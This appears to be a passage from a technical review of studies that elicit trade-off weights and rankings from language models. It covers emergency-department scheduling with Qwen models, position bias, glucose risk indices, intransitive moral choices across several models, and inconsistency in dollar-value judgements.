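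Expertise matters more for some parts of the decision than for others. A doctor can judge better than a member of the public how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. But as Freedman and colleagues point out, medical training doesn't seem especially useful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children. The Global Burden of Disease study likewise turned from health professionals to the public for its weights. For housing aid, a model's resemblance to online participants is weak evidence that it could replace caseworkers, who know the services and meet the applicants.

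Asking about results instead of individual patients is one way to make better use of each group. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, argue that choosing between two patients mixes up what people want from a transplant system with how the system should achieve it. They had people compare overall outcomes for heart transplants, including deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, and let them call two outcomes equal. Each person answered about 40 questions, and an algorithm then searched for the allocation policy that scored best under the weights derived from the answers. The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but the models predicted the participants' choices no more accurately than a simple weighted sum of the outcomes did.

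## Weights for an emergency department inferred from model choices

Zilberstein and colleagues used people's choices between overall outcomes to find a transplant policy. Boresta and colleagues did something similar for an emergency department, but language models made all the choices. They estimated a trade-off weight from these choices and used it to pick a schedule. Their work shows how much a decision can change when a weight is uncertain.

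### The options and the questions

The schedules come from *Managing low–acuity patients in an Emergency Department through simulation–based multiobjective optimization* (Boresta, Giovannelli and Roma, 2024), which describes a simulation of Policlinico Umberto I, a hospital in Rome. The hospital's managers wanted to relieve crowding by treating more patients in a separate unit for minor injuries. The simulation produced eleven configurations, labelled A to K, which differ in the unit's opening hours and the share of patients treated there. They range from A, with the shortest average wait (87.7 minutes) and the longest opening hours (80 a week), to K, with the longest wait (95.8 minutes) and the shortest hours (21 a week). No configuration has both a shorter wait and shorter opening hours than another, so choosing between them requires a trade-off.

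The average wait is taken over eight groups of patients, defined by urgency and treatment area, and counts each group equally. In January 2018 the largest group had 1,316 patients and the smallest had 45, so the average isn't what a typical patient experiences.

Boresta and colleagues ran the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 locally, with reasoning switched off, and gave them pairs of configurations to compare. A small table listed the waits and opening hours for each pair, and the model picked Option 1 or Option 2. Each prompt described these outcomes from the perspective of a patient, a physician or operations staff, but did not specify how much either outcome should count.

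Eleven configurations make 55 pairs. For each model and role, Boresta and colleagues used 24 pairs, shown in both orders, to estimate the weight. They then asked the model about all 55 pairs in both orders. They used the 31 new pairs to test whether the estimates could predict choices, and the 24 repeated pairs to measure how often the model gave the same answer to an identical question.

### One pair in the choice model

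The choice model is the logit from the earlier minor injuries example, in rescaled units:

log-odds of choosing the shorter wait = θ_w × Δw − θ_c × Δc + γ × z

Here Δw is the number of minutes saved divided by 15, Δc is the number of extra opening hours divided by 63, and z is +1 or −1 depending on the order, as before. The weight on waiting is again the waiting coefficient's share of the total:

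λ = θ_w / (θ_w + θ_c)

In the original units, a minute of waiting is worth 4.2 × λ / (1 − λ) weekly opening hours, because 63 / 15 is 4.2. At a weight of 0.5, a minute is worth 4.2 hours, and at 0.75 it is worth 12.6. At a weight of 1, opening hours don't count.

Configuration E has a wait of 88.9 minutes and 56 opening hours, and G has 89.9 minutes and 48 hours. E saves 0.99 minutes, so Δw is 0.066, and it needs 8 more hours, so Δc is 0.127. With invented coefficients of 20 for waiting, 10 for hours and 1.5 for order, the log-odds of choosing E are:

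- **E as Option 1:** 1.32 − 1.27 + 1.5 = 1.55, a probability of 82%.
- **E as Option 2:** 1.32 − 1.27 − 1.5 = −1.45, a probability of 19%.

The two outcomes almost cancel, so most of the answers depend on the order of the options. The weight is still 20 / 30, or 0.67, because its formula does not include the order term.

### A benchmark that ignores the options

Dividing θ_w by the sum of the two coefficients gives a number between 0 and 1 even if the answers barely depend on waits or opening hours. Boresta and colleagues therefore compared their choice model with a position-only benchmark, which predicts the same probability of choosing Option 1 for every pair.

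On the new pairs, the choice model was no more accurate than the benchmark, because both predicted Option 1 every time. Their accuracy was therefore the share of questions on which the 9B model picked Option 1, which was 87.1% in the patient role, 90.3% in the physician role and 85.5% in the operations role.

Accuracy is a crude test because it counts a 51% prediction the same as a 99% one. Boresta and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. For the 9B model, including the outcomes improved the score by only 0.002 to 0.006, and all three 95% intervals included zero.

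The 27B model's answers depended more on the outcomes. Including them improved the score from 0.170 to 0.095 in the patient role and from 0.213 to 0.142 in the operations role. In the physician role, the improvement was 0.009, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.048. Outcomes clearly helped predict choices in two of the six combinations of model and role.

The improvement in the patient role is somewhat overstated. The 27B model chose Option 1 in 82.3% of the new comparisons in that role, and a constant prediction of 82.3% would have scored 0.146. About a third of the improvement therefore comes from the benchmark predicting the wrong rate, because Boresta and colleagues had fitted it to the other 24 pairs.

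### Swapped options and obvious choices

The reported order agreement and the share of choices for Option 1 are enough to work out what each model did on the 31 new pairs:

| Model and role | Same configuration in both orders | Option 1 both times | Option 2 both times | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 8 | 23 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 9B, physician | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 9B, operations | 7 | 23 | 1 | 0.23 |
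| 27B, patient | 11 | 20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 27B, physician | 9 | 21 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 27B, operations | 19 | 12 | 0 | 0.61 |

Guessing can't explain these contradictions, because 124 of the 126 favoured Option 1.

When the order stayed the same, the models repeated their answers 75% to 90% of the time. The people in Haagsma and colleagues' survey repeated theirs 75% of the time when the order stayed the same and 73% of the time after a swap. The Qwen models were therefore at least as consistent as people on identical questions, but far less consistent after a swap. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked about different things.

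Boresta and colleagues also added five pairs in which one option had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours, making it better whatever the weight. The 27B model chose the better option every time in all three roles. The 9B model chose it seven times out of ten as a patient, nine as a physician and eight as operations staff. All six of its mistakes were among the 15 questions that listed the better option second.

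Mistakes on the obvious pairs are a clear warning, but a lack of mistakes is only weak evidence that a model will be consistent on trade-offs. In the physician role, the 27B model made no mistakes on the obvious pairs but kept its choice on only 29% of the pairs that required a trade-off.

### The estimated weights

The table gives each weight with its 95% interval and the number of weekly opening hours that a minute of waiting would be worth.

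| Model and role | Weight on waiting | 95% interval | Hours per minute | Range of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.70 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 9.8 | any |
| 9B, physician | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | no limit | any |
| 9B, operations | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.00 | no limit | 5.1 or more |
| 27B, patient | 0.75 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 12.6 | 10.3 or more |
| 27B, physician | 0.72 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 10.8 | 8.5 or more |
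| 27B, operations | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 7.6 | 5.8 to 16.8 |

The 9B model's weights are nearly useless. In the operations role, opening hours have no weight, although someone in that role might be expected to care about resources. In the patient and physician roles, the intervals cover every possible weight.

The 27B model's weights are better, but only the operations role's interval excludes both extremes. Even that interval is wider than it looks, because a minute counts almost three times as much at a weight of 0.80 as at 0.58. The intervals for the three roles overlap, so the weights are not good evidence that the roles produced different priorities.

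Boresta and colleagues calculated the intervals by simulating 1,000 sets of answers from each fitted choice model and re-estimating the weight from each set. This assumes that the choice model is right, including that order has the same effect on every pair. Yin and colleagues' CV results give reason to doubt that order effects are the same for all pairs, so the true uncertainty may be greater. Assuming a single trade-off between waiting and hours seems less of a problem, because predictions did not consistently improve when Boresta and colleagues gave every configuration its own Bradley-Terry score instead.

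### Where a different weight changes the schedule

To choose a schedule, Boresta and colleagues gave each configuration a score and picked the lowest:

score = λ × (wait − 85) / 15 + (1 − λ) × (hours − 21) / 63

As the weight on waiting rises, the best configuration changes at a series of switching weights, where two configurations have equal scores. Applying the formula to the simulated outcomes gives these ranges:

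| Weight on waiting | Hours per minute | Best configuration | Average wait (minutes) | Weekly opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.49 | below 4.1 | K | 95.8 | 21 |
| 0.49 to 0.56 | 4.1 to 5.4 | J | 92.1 | 36 |
| 0.56 to 0.66 | 5.4 to 8.1 | G | 89.9 | 48 |
| 0.66 to 0.80 | 8.1 to 16.4 | E | 88.9 | 56 |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 16.4 to 17.7 | C | 88.2 | 68 |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | 17.7 to 37.2 | B | 87.8 | 74 |
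| Above 0.90 | above 37.2 | A | 87.7 | 80 |

The other four configurations are never best at any single weight.

An error in the weight is more likely to change the choice when the weight is close to a value at which the best option changes. GPT-5.4's direct answers overstated the value of a longer life by about 45%. If a minute were truly worth 10 opening hours, an error of that size would give an estimate of 14.5 hours, and E would still be best. If a minute were truly worth 7 hours, the same error would give an estimate of about 10 hours and change the choice from G to E.

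For the 27B model in the operations role, the inferred weight is close to 0.6583, where the selected schedule switches between E and G. The weight fitted to the model's answers is 0.6446, which selects G, while the average weight over the 1,000 simulated sets is 0.6620, which selects E. Both are reasonable summaries of the same 48 answers, but one schedule opens the unit for eight more hours a week than the other and shortens the average wait by about a minute.

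Choosing the wrong option makes little difference near a weight where the best option changes, because the two scores are almost equal. At a weight of 0.6620, picking G instead of E worsens the score by only 0.2%. But this assumes that the model's weight is roughly right. If the hospital's staff thought a minute was worth two opening hours, K would be best, and both E and G would keep the unit open more than twice as long as the staff wanted.

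The hospital's existing schedule had an average wait of 91.8 minutes with 72 opening hours, and seven of the eleven configurations, including E and G, improve on both. If the simulation is accurate, a planner could reject the existing schedule without knowing a precise weight or asking anyone about trade-offs.

### Choosing for the worst case

A planner can use the whole interval of weights instead of a single one. Under Boresta and colleagues' robust rule, the planner finds each configuration's worst (highest) score over the interval, then picks the configuration whose worst score is lowest. The score changes linearly with the weight, so its worst value is always at one end of the interval.

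For the 27B model's operations role, the ends are 0.58 and 0.80. E scores 0.384 at the lower end and 0.318 at the upper end, and G scores 0.369 and 0.346. G's worst score (0.369) is about 4% lower than E's (0.384), so the rule ranks G above E.

| Model and role | Choice with fitted weight | Choice with average weight | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | E | E | H |
| 9B, physician | A | E | H |
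| 9B, operations | A | B | G |
| 27B, patient | E | B | E |
| 27B, physician | E | E | E |
| 27B, operations | G | E | G |

The robust choice differs from the choice with the average weight in five of the six cases. In those five, it has 8 to 26 fewer opening hours a week and a wait 1 to 2.1 minutes longer. But it differs from the choice with the fitted weight in only three cases, all with the 9B model. The headline figure of five in six therefore depends partly on which single weight is used for comparison.

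A robust choice also can't make up for uninformative answers. In two of the 9B model's roles, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the rule would select H whatever the respondent had said. H is a compromise between the two outcomes, with a wait of 90.4 minutes and 46 opening hours, and its selection doesn't reflect the views of patients or physicians.

The rule also depends on where the scales start. Measuring waits from 75 minutes instead of 85 would raise every configuration's score equally at any given weight, so the choice at that weight would not change. But the increase would be larger at higher weights, which would move the worst case for E and G to the upper end of the interval. E's worst score would then be 0.852 and G's 0.879, and the rule would prefer E. Boresta and colleagues keep the scales fixed for this reason. A planner who uses the rule should check that the result does not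 depend on an arbitrary starting point.

### Uncertain weights and position bias

These changes of schedule show how sensitive the decision is to an uncertain weight, but not that position bias caused a bad decision. Every pair appeared in both orders and the choice model had an order term, so a constant preference for Option 1 would not by itself favour shorter waits or fewer hours. Position bias probably widened the intervals, because an answer that depends on order carries little information about the outcomes. But a respondent with no position bias could also have a wide interval and a different robust choice if it answered only a few questions, or answered many at random.

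Measuring the harm from position bias requires knowing which schedule the same respondent would have chosen without it, or which one real patients and staff would choose. Boresta and colleagues had no human answers and do not claim that the weights match those of patients, physicians or managers. Even a narrow interval around 0.64 would not have shown whether they match.

The models are also much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Boresta and colleagues compressed them to run locally and did not let them reason. They added the 27B model after seeing the 9B results, so the size comparison is exploratory. The larger model had higher order agreement in every role, but two models from one family are too few to tell whether agreement would keep rising with size. The analysis treats the simulated waits as exact, although they often differ by only a minute or so between the schedules compared.

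### Comparing models' choices with a clinical index

*What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) studied another medical trade-off, this time with a human reference. People with type 1 diabetes try to avoid both low and high blood glucose, but reducing one can increase the other. The researchers created artificial patient profiles for three kinds of insulin therapy, each with summary statistics from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that tracks glucose throughout the day. Five commercial models compared the profiles in pairs, and the researchers turned the choices into a ranking.

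They compared this ranking with two measures. Time in range is the share of time a patient's glucose stays within the target range, so an hour slightly too low counts the same as an hour slightly too high. The Glycemia Risk Index distinguishes between them. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how 330 experienced clinicians ranked the glucose records of 225 adults, and how researchers then built a formula to predict those rankings. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* gives the formula, which multiplies out to:

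index = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 0.8 × high + 1.6 × very high

Each term is the percentage of time spent in that range, and a higher index means greater risk, up to a maximum of 100. Dividing 2.4 by 0.8 gives a trade-off weight of 3, so an hour of mildly low glucose counts as much as three hours of mildly high glucose. A model's choices can be compared with this reference weight, but the emergency department study had no such reference.

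Newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the index than older models' rankings. Chandak and colleagues then changed individual parts of the profiles and found cases where models weighed mildly low against mildly high glucose differently from the index. They conclude that high average agreement can hide clinically important differences in how models prioritise risks.

As in the first hospital example, the index and a model would disagree only on pairs that tie at a weight between their two weights. Suppose one patient spends 4% of the time mildly low and 20% mildly high, and another spends 2% mildly low and 28% mildly high. They tie at a weight of 4, so the index, with its weight of 3, favours the first, while a model with a weight of 5 would favour the second.

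The index's weights summarise clinicians' rankings, so it is not a neutral standard either. Researchers still need to establish how well it predicts long-term complications. A model that weighs mild lows differently departs from clinical opinion, but that alone doesn't show that its weights would lead to worse health or that patients would disagree with them.

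## Cycles in models' moral comparisons

A trade-off weight only makes sense if the respondent's choices fit a ranking. Boresta and colleagues could calculate what a minute of waiting was worth because their formula gives every schedule a score. Scores always form a ranking, so no set of them can reproduce circular choices.

Two studies from late 2026 used mostly moral questions to test whether models' choices fit a single ranking. Both found many failures, but they seem to disagree about whether a mixture of several rankings can explain those failures.

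### Cycles and chatbot leaderboards

Cycles first became a problem when developers used models to rank chatbots. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, now long out of date, compare the answers of three chatbots at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on about 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

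AlpacaEval, the leaderboard Xu and colleagues studied, ranks chatbots by how often each beats a single fixed opponent. When they used each of 20 chatbots as the opponent in turn, only 20% kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Averaging the verdicts over all instructions removed the cycles, but a single score for each chatbot still couldn't explain all the win rates. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level against each other, but they beat Claude 3 Opus 72% and 68% of the time, respectively. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave a ranking slightly closer to the human one.

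Position bias caused some of these cycles but not all. A few of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles consisted entirely of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two options was swapped. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles.

### How often people's choices cycle

People's choices can also form cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students pairs from a series of five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but to consider the chance when the gambles were further apart. One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles,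 but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

Six of the eight students failed the weak test, meaning no ranking fitted their majority choices. But Tversky had chosen these eight from a group of 18 because their answers in a trial session followed this pattern. The experiment therefore shows that people can have circular preferences, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

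Later researchers doubted even that, because a cycle can easily appear by chance when someone's choices are close to an even split. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) cites a 1985 reanalysis in which only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant.

They also object to the weak test itself, because someone whose ranking changes from day to day can fail it without ever making a circular judgement. In their example, an academic always picks whichever of two meeting places is nearer. She teaches next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays, so her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

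Regenwetter and colleagues prefer to test whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choice rates. For three options, the rates must satisfy this condition, however the options are labelled:

rate of A over B + rate of B over C − rate of A over C ≤ 1

Suppose another academic picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. His ranking can put B above A on at most 10% of days and C above B on at most 10%. On the other days, which make up at least 80%, his ranking must be ABC, so he has to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, he passes the weak test but fails the mixture test.

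Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture test to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, some from experiments designed to produce cycles. They found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Individuals also look more consistent under these tests. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the choices of 30 people, 18 of whom the original study had classified as intransitive. A transitive model fitted 14 people best, and a model that allows cycles fitted seven best. The evidence for the other nine was too weak to decide between the models.

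Cycles are rare but probably real. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox in which A usually pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on noise.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best human benchmark for moral questions. All 28 participants made choices consistent with a single ranking plus noise, and also with a mixture of rankings. The single-ranking model fitted badly when it allowed very little noise, and a statistical comparison favoured the mixture. People seem to have moral priorities that are orderly at any one moment but uncertain.

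### Three tests on five models

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which is still among the strongest models. Each question was which of two situations was morally worse. In one situation, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, the American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

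Each situation violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. A group contains one situation per principle, which gives 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups, ranging from the most serious violations to the mildest, and showed every pair in both orders. With five models, this produced 60 sets of 21 choice rates.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the start of the reply instead of asking each question many times. This gives the exact choice rate, but only for an answer without reasoning. The method also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, for which these probabilities are not available.

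They then applied three tests to each set: the weak test, a stricter version in which the higher principle of every pair must win at least 90% of the time, and the mixture test.

The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Weak test | 90% test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
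| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes on the weak test are many more than chance would produce. If a model picked the winner of each pair at random, its 21 choices would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. But the preferences behind these rankings were often slight. DeepSeek had a ranking in nine sets, but in each of them it followed the ranking less than 90% of the time on at least one pair.

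The low pass rate on the mixture test makes the models look less consistent than they are, because the test allows no errors on top of the mixture. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so the model must always pick A over C to pass. A model that does so only 92% of the time fails, although it clearly ranks the options A, B, C. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test.

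The tests were also stricter for the models than for the 28 people. A person's choice rates are estimates from a limited number of answers, so the human tests allowed for sampling error. The models' rates are exact, so even a tiny violation counts. For example, a model fails the weak test if it picks A over B 51% of the time, B over C 51% and A over C 49%. No realistic survey could detect such a cycle in a person. The gap between 28 out of 28 people and 36 out of 60 sets therefore exaggerates the difference between people and models by an unknown amount.

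### Reversing the order

Reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. A swap between two neighbouring principles counted as a change, just as a complete reversal would. GPT-5.2's ranking changed in three of six groups, but only through swaps between neighbours, and stayed the same in two others.

For the remaining group, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced the same cycle in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain it. The three situations were a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product.

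Llama 4, Gemini and Grok changed much more. Between them, they produced a ranking in both orders for only five groups. In all five, the second ranking was almost the reverse of the first, with 17 to 20 of the 21 judgements flipped.

A model that nearly always picked the same position would flip that many judgements, but its rankings would depend on where the situations appeared instead of what they described. Grok was apparently responding to the content, because in the original order its rankings for two different groups each differed from GPT-5.2's by a single swap between neighbours. The same mirror images would appear if someone had matched the answers in the reversed order to the wrong situations. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so researchers can check for this error before treating the 26 cases as evidence of position bias.

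### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 rates for every pair of principles, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, while Llama 4 still failed. The four models ranked the principles very similarly, with violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Most of the people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* put the same two principles first and last.

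This agreement hides how the models answered individual questions. Gemini passed the mixture test on average but failed on all 12 separate sets. The average rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its average ranking matches its ranking for the fourth group, in both orders.

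Averaging a model's choices across sets of comparisons can produce a ranking that none of the sets contains. For example, in one set a model might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. In another, it might make the opposite choices, also 80% of the time. The averages would all be 50%. If the model also leaned very slightly towards A and slightly away from C, the averages would rank A first, B second and C third.

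Averaging can never make a model fail the mixture test if all its separate sets pass, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. It can only turn failures into passes. For the weak test, averaging can also do the reverse and create a cycle from two sets that each have a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 60% | 90% | ABC |
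| Set 2 | 20% | 90% | 0% | BCA |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | none (cycle) |

An average ranking can still be useful to someone who is writing one rule for many cases and wants to know which principle usually matters most. But it may be a poor guide to how the model would choose in a particular case. Two respondents with the same average ranking may disagree about most individual cases.

The average rankings may reflect how bad the particular acts were rather than how the models rank the principles. In every group, human raters had judged the violation of physical care to be more serious than the violation of loyalty. A model that only compared the two acts, without any general view about care and loyalty, would also put physical care above loyalty.

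### Mixtures of rankings in open-weight models

Chawla and colleagues, whose car-crash cycle appeared earlier, think a model's cycles may come from several rankings that are each consistent. A model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so its answers may resemble majority votes in a group whose members disagree. Such votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking, as happens with the academic's three rankings.

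To test this idea, they gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 options each. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two Moral Machine characters a car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. They gave each model every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and labelled the options with random letters.

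Chawla and colleagues used the strong test, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For each model and task, they averaged the choice rates' shortfall from this requirement, in percentage points, over all sets of three options. They then subtracted the shortfall that sampling error would produce if the model had a single ranking.

The remaining shortfall was statistically significant for nearly every model and task. It stayed significant in the reported results when each combination of prompt and order was analysed separately, so inconsistent answers across prompts or orders can't fully explain it. With the prompt and order fixed, the typical excess on the Moral Machine task ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations was significant but negligible, at 0.02 points. People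 often fail the strong test too, so these results do not show that the models are less coherent than people.

### Predicting choices with several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each choice, the mixture picks one set of scores at random and uses it to calculate the probability of each answer. It also includes some chance that the answer is a coin toss. If two sets of scores have weights of 60% and 40% and give A a 90% and a 20% chance of beating B, respectively, then A wins 62% of the time, ignoring coin tosses.

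A mixture has more parameters than a single Bradley-Terry model, so it nearly always fits the data better. To make the comparison fair, the researchers fitted both to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the choices for the rest. The mixture did at least as well as the single model in most cases. It improved predictions most for the Moral Machine and half-life tasks, while the gains for jokes and cities were small or absent.

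The human Moral Machine choices also split into several rankings:

- **59% of choices** came from a ranking that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals.
- **26%** came from a ranking that protects doctors, executives and people who cross legally, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
- **15%** came from a ranking with no clear relation to the main one.

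Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had a single ranking, which correlated at 0.68 with the largest human one. If researchers used it in place of people, they would miss the views behind the other 41% of choices. Hung and colleagues suspected the same problem in the political science experiments. The older Gemma 3 12B had about two rankings, and neither resembled either of the two main human ones.

The human and model mixtures may have different causes. The human data combine answers from many people, so the three rankings could belong to different groups. A model's rankings all come from repeated answers by the same model.

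The factual tasks suggest that a mixture doesn't always reflect conflicting values. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small reasoning model, placed it 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular facts. Some of the mixtures in the moral task could have a similar cause, such as inconsistent readings of the characters' descriptions.

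A mixture doesn't explain every violation either. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking on the Moral Machine task, yet it fell short of the strong test by 3.3 percentage points more than a single ranking would predict. Gemma 3 12B had one ranking on each of the other three tasks, and its shortfall was also significantly larger than predicted. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors related across comparisons could also cause violations, and that their analysis can't distinguish these from a mixture. The models might also follow a rule like that of Tversky's students, who used different attributes for small and large differences.

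### Why the two studies differ on mixtures

Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings usually failed, while Chawla and colleagues found that they often predicted choices better. These results are compatible, partly because the two papers define "random utility model" differently. Wasson and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for any mixture of rankings, whereas Chawla and colleagues use it only for models that give each option one fixed score plus independent noise. Models of this narrower kind must pass the strong test.

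The table shows how five invented sets of choice rates fare on the tests.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak test | 90% test | Strong test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 100% | 100% | 92% | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | fail | fail | fail | fail |

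The rates of 60%, 60% and 55% rule out a random utility model as Chawla and colleagues define it, but not as Wasson and colleagues define it. A respondent can pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse.

The studies also set different standards for success. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce every rate, while Chawla and colleagues asked only whether it predicted new choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did. No mixture can produce rates of 100%, 100% and 92%, but one can predict 97%, 97% and 95%, which is within three percentage points of each rate and accurate enough for most purposes.

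Chawla and colleagues' mixture is a special case of the mixtures of rankings that Wasson and colleagues tested. Each draw of noise added to a Bradley-Terry model's scores produces a ranking, so even a single Bradley-Terry model is a mixture of rankings. If a set of choices fails the mixture test, neither a Bradley-Terry model nor a mixture of them can fit the choices exactly, even if it predicts them well.

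Whether a model reasons before answering may also matter. Wasson and colleagues used the first piece of text in answers given without reasoning, and they point out that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. In the life-story survey, GPT-5.4's direct and reasoned answers implied different weights. Several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering and still failed the strong test, so reasoning does not reliably remove these inconsistencies. Neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning makes cycles more or less common.

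## Judgements of how much better: dollar amounts and importance ratios

A choice between two options shows which one a respondent prefers but not by how much, so analysts need many choices to estimate a trade-off weight. Some methods ask for the size of the difference directly. If a model answers that a traveller would pay $60 more for a flight that is an hour shorter, that one answer is a trade-off weight. But the analyst has to trust the number, and even a respondent whose choices form no cycles can give amounts that contradict each other.

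### Two checks on dollar answers

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a user wanted, such as a short trip at a reasonable price. The models then estimated two kinds of amount for flights, flats and hotel rooms. One was the most the user would pay for an item described without a price. The other was how much to add to, or take off, the price of the second of two offers to make the user indifferent between them.

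The two types of answer should agree if each item has a single dollar value to the user and the benefit of an offer is that value minus the offer's price. This assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, which would not be true for someone on a tight budget.

Suppose flight A takes 8 hours and costs $200, flight B takes 5 hours and costs $320, and flight M, in between, takes 6.5 hours and costs $260. An invented model gives these answers:

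| Question | Answer | B's advantage over A | Value of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | B could cost $20 more | $20 | $47 |
| A against M, then M against B | M could cost $30 more, then B $20 more | $50 | $57 |
| Each flight on its own | A is worth $300 and B is worth $500 | $80 | $67 |

The first check compares the direct answer ($20) with the sum along the path through M ($50). The second compares the direct answer with the two separate valuations, in which the user gains $100 from A and $180 from B, so B should be $80 ahead. The last column is B's advantage plus the $120 difference in price, divided by the three hours saved. The value of an hour rises from $47 to $67 just because the analyst asked a different question.

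The preferred offer can change too. If the model had answered directly that B would need to be $20 cheaper, a booking program using that answer would pick A, while one using the separate valuations would pick B.

### The size of the discrepancies

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, in separate conversations. They then searched for the item values that best fitted each model's average answers. Each item could have any value, so a poor fit can't result from a wrong assumption about how much an hour or a square foot is worth.

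The first three columns of the table give the typical remaining error (the root mean squared error) as a share of the average price. The next two give the share of comparisons that failed each check. A comparison failed if the 95% interval for the discrepancy excluded zero. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which the direct answer and the separate valuations clearly favoured different offers.

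| Model | Flights | Flats | Hotels | Failed path check | Failed valuation check | Reversals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% | 2 |
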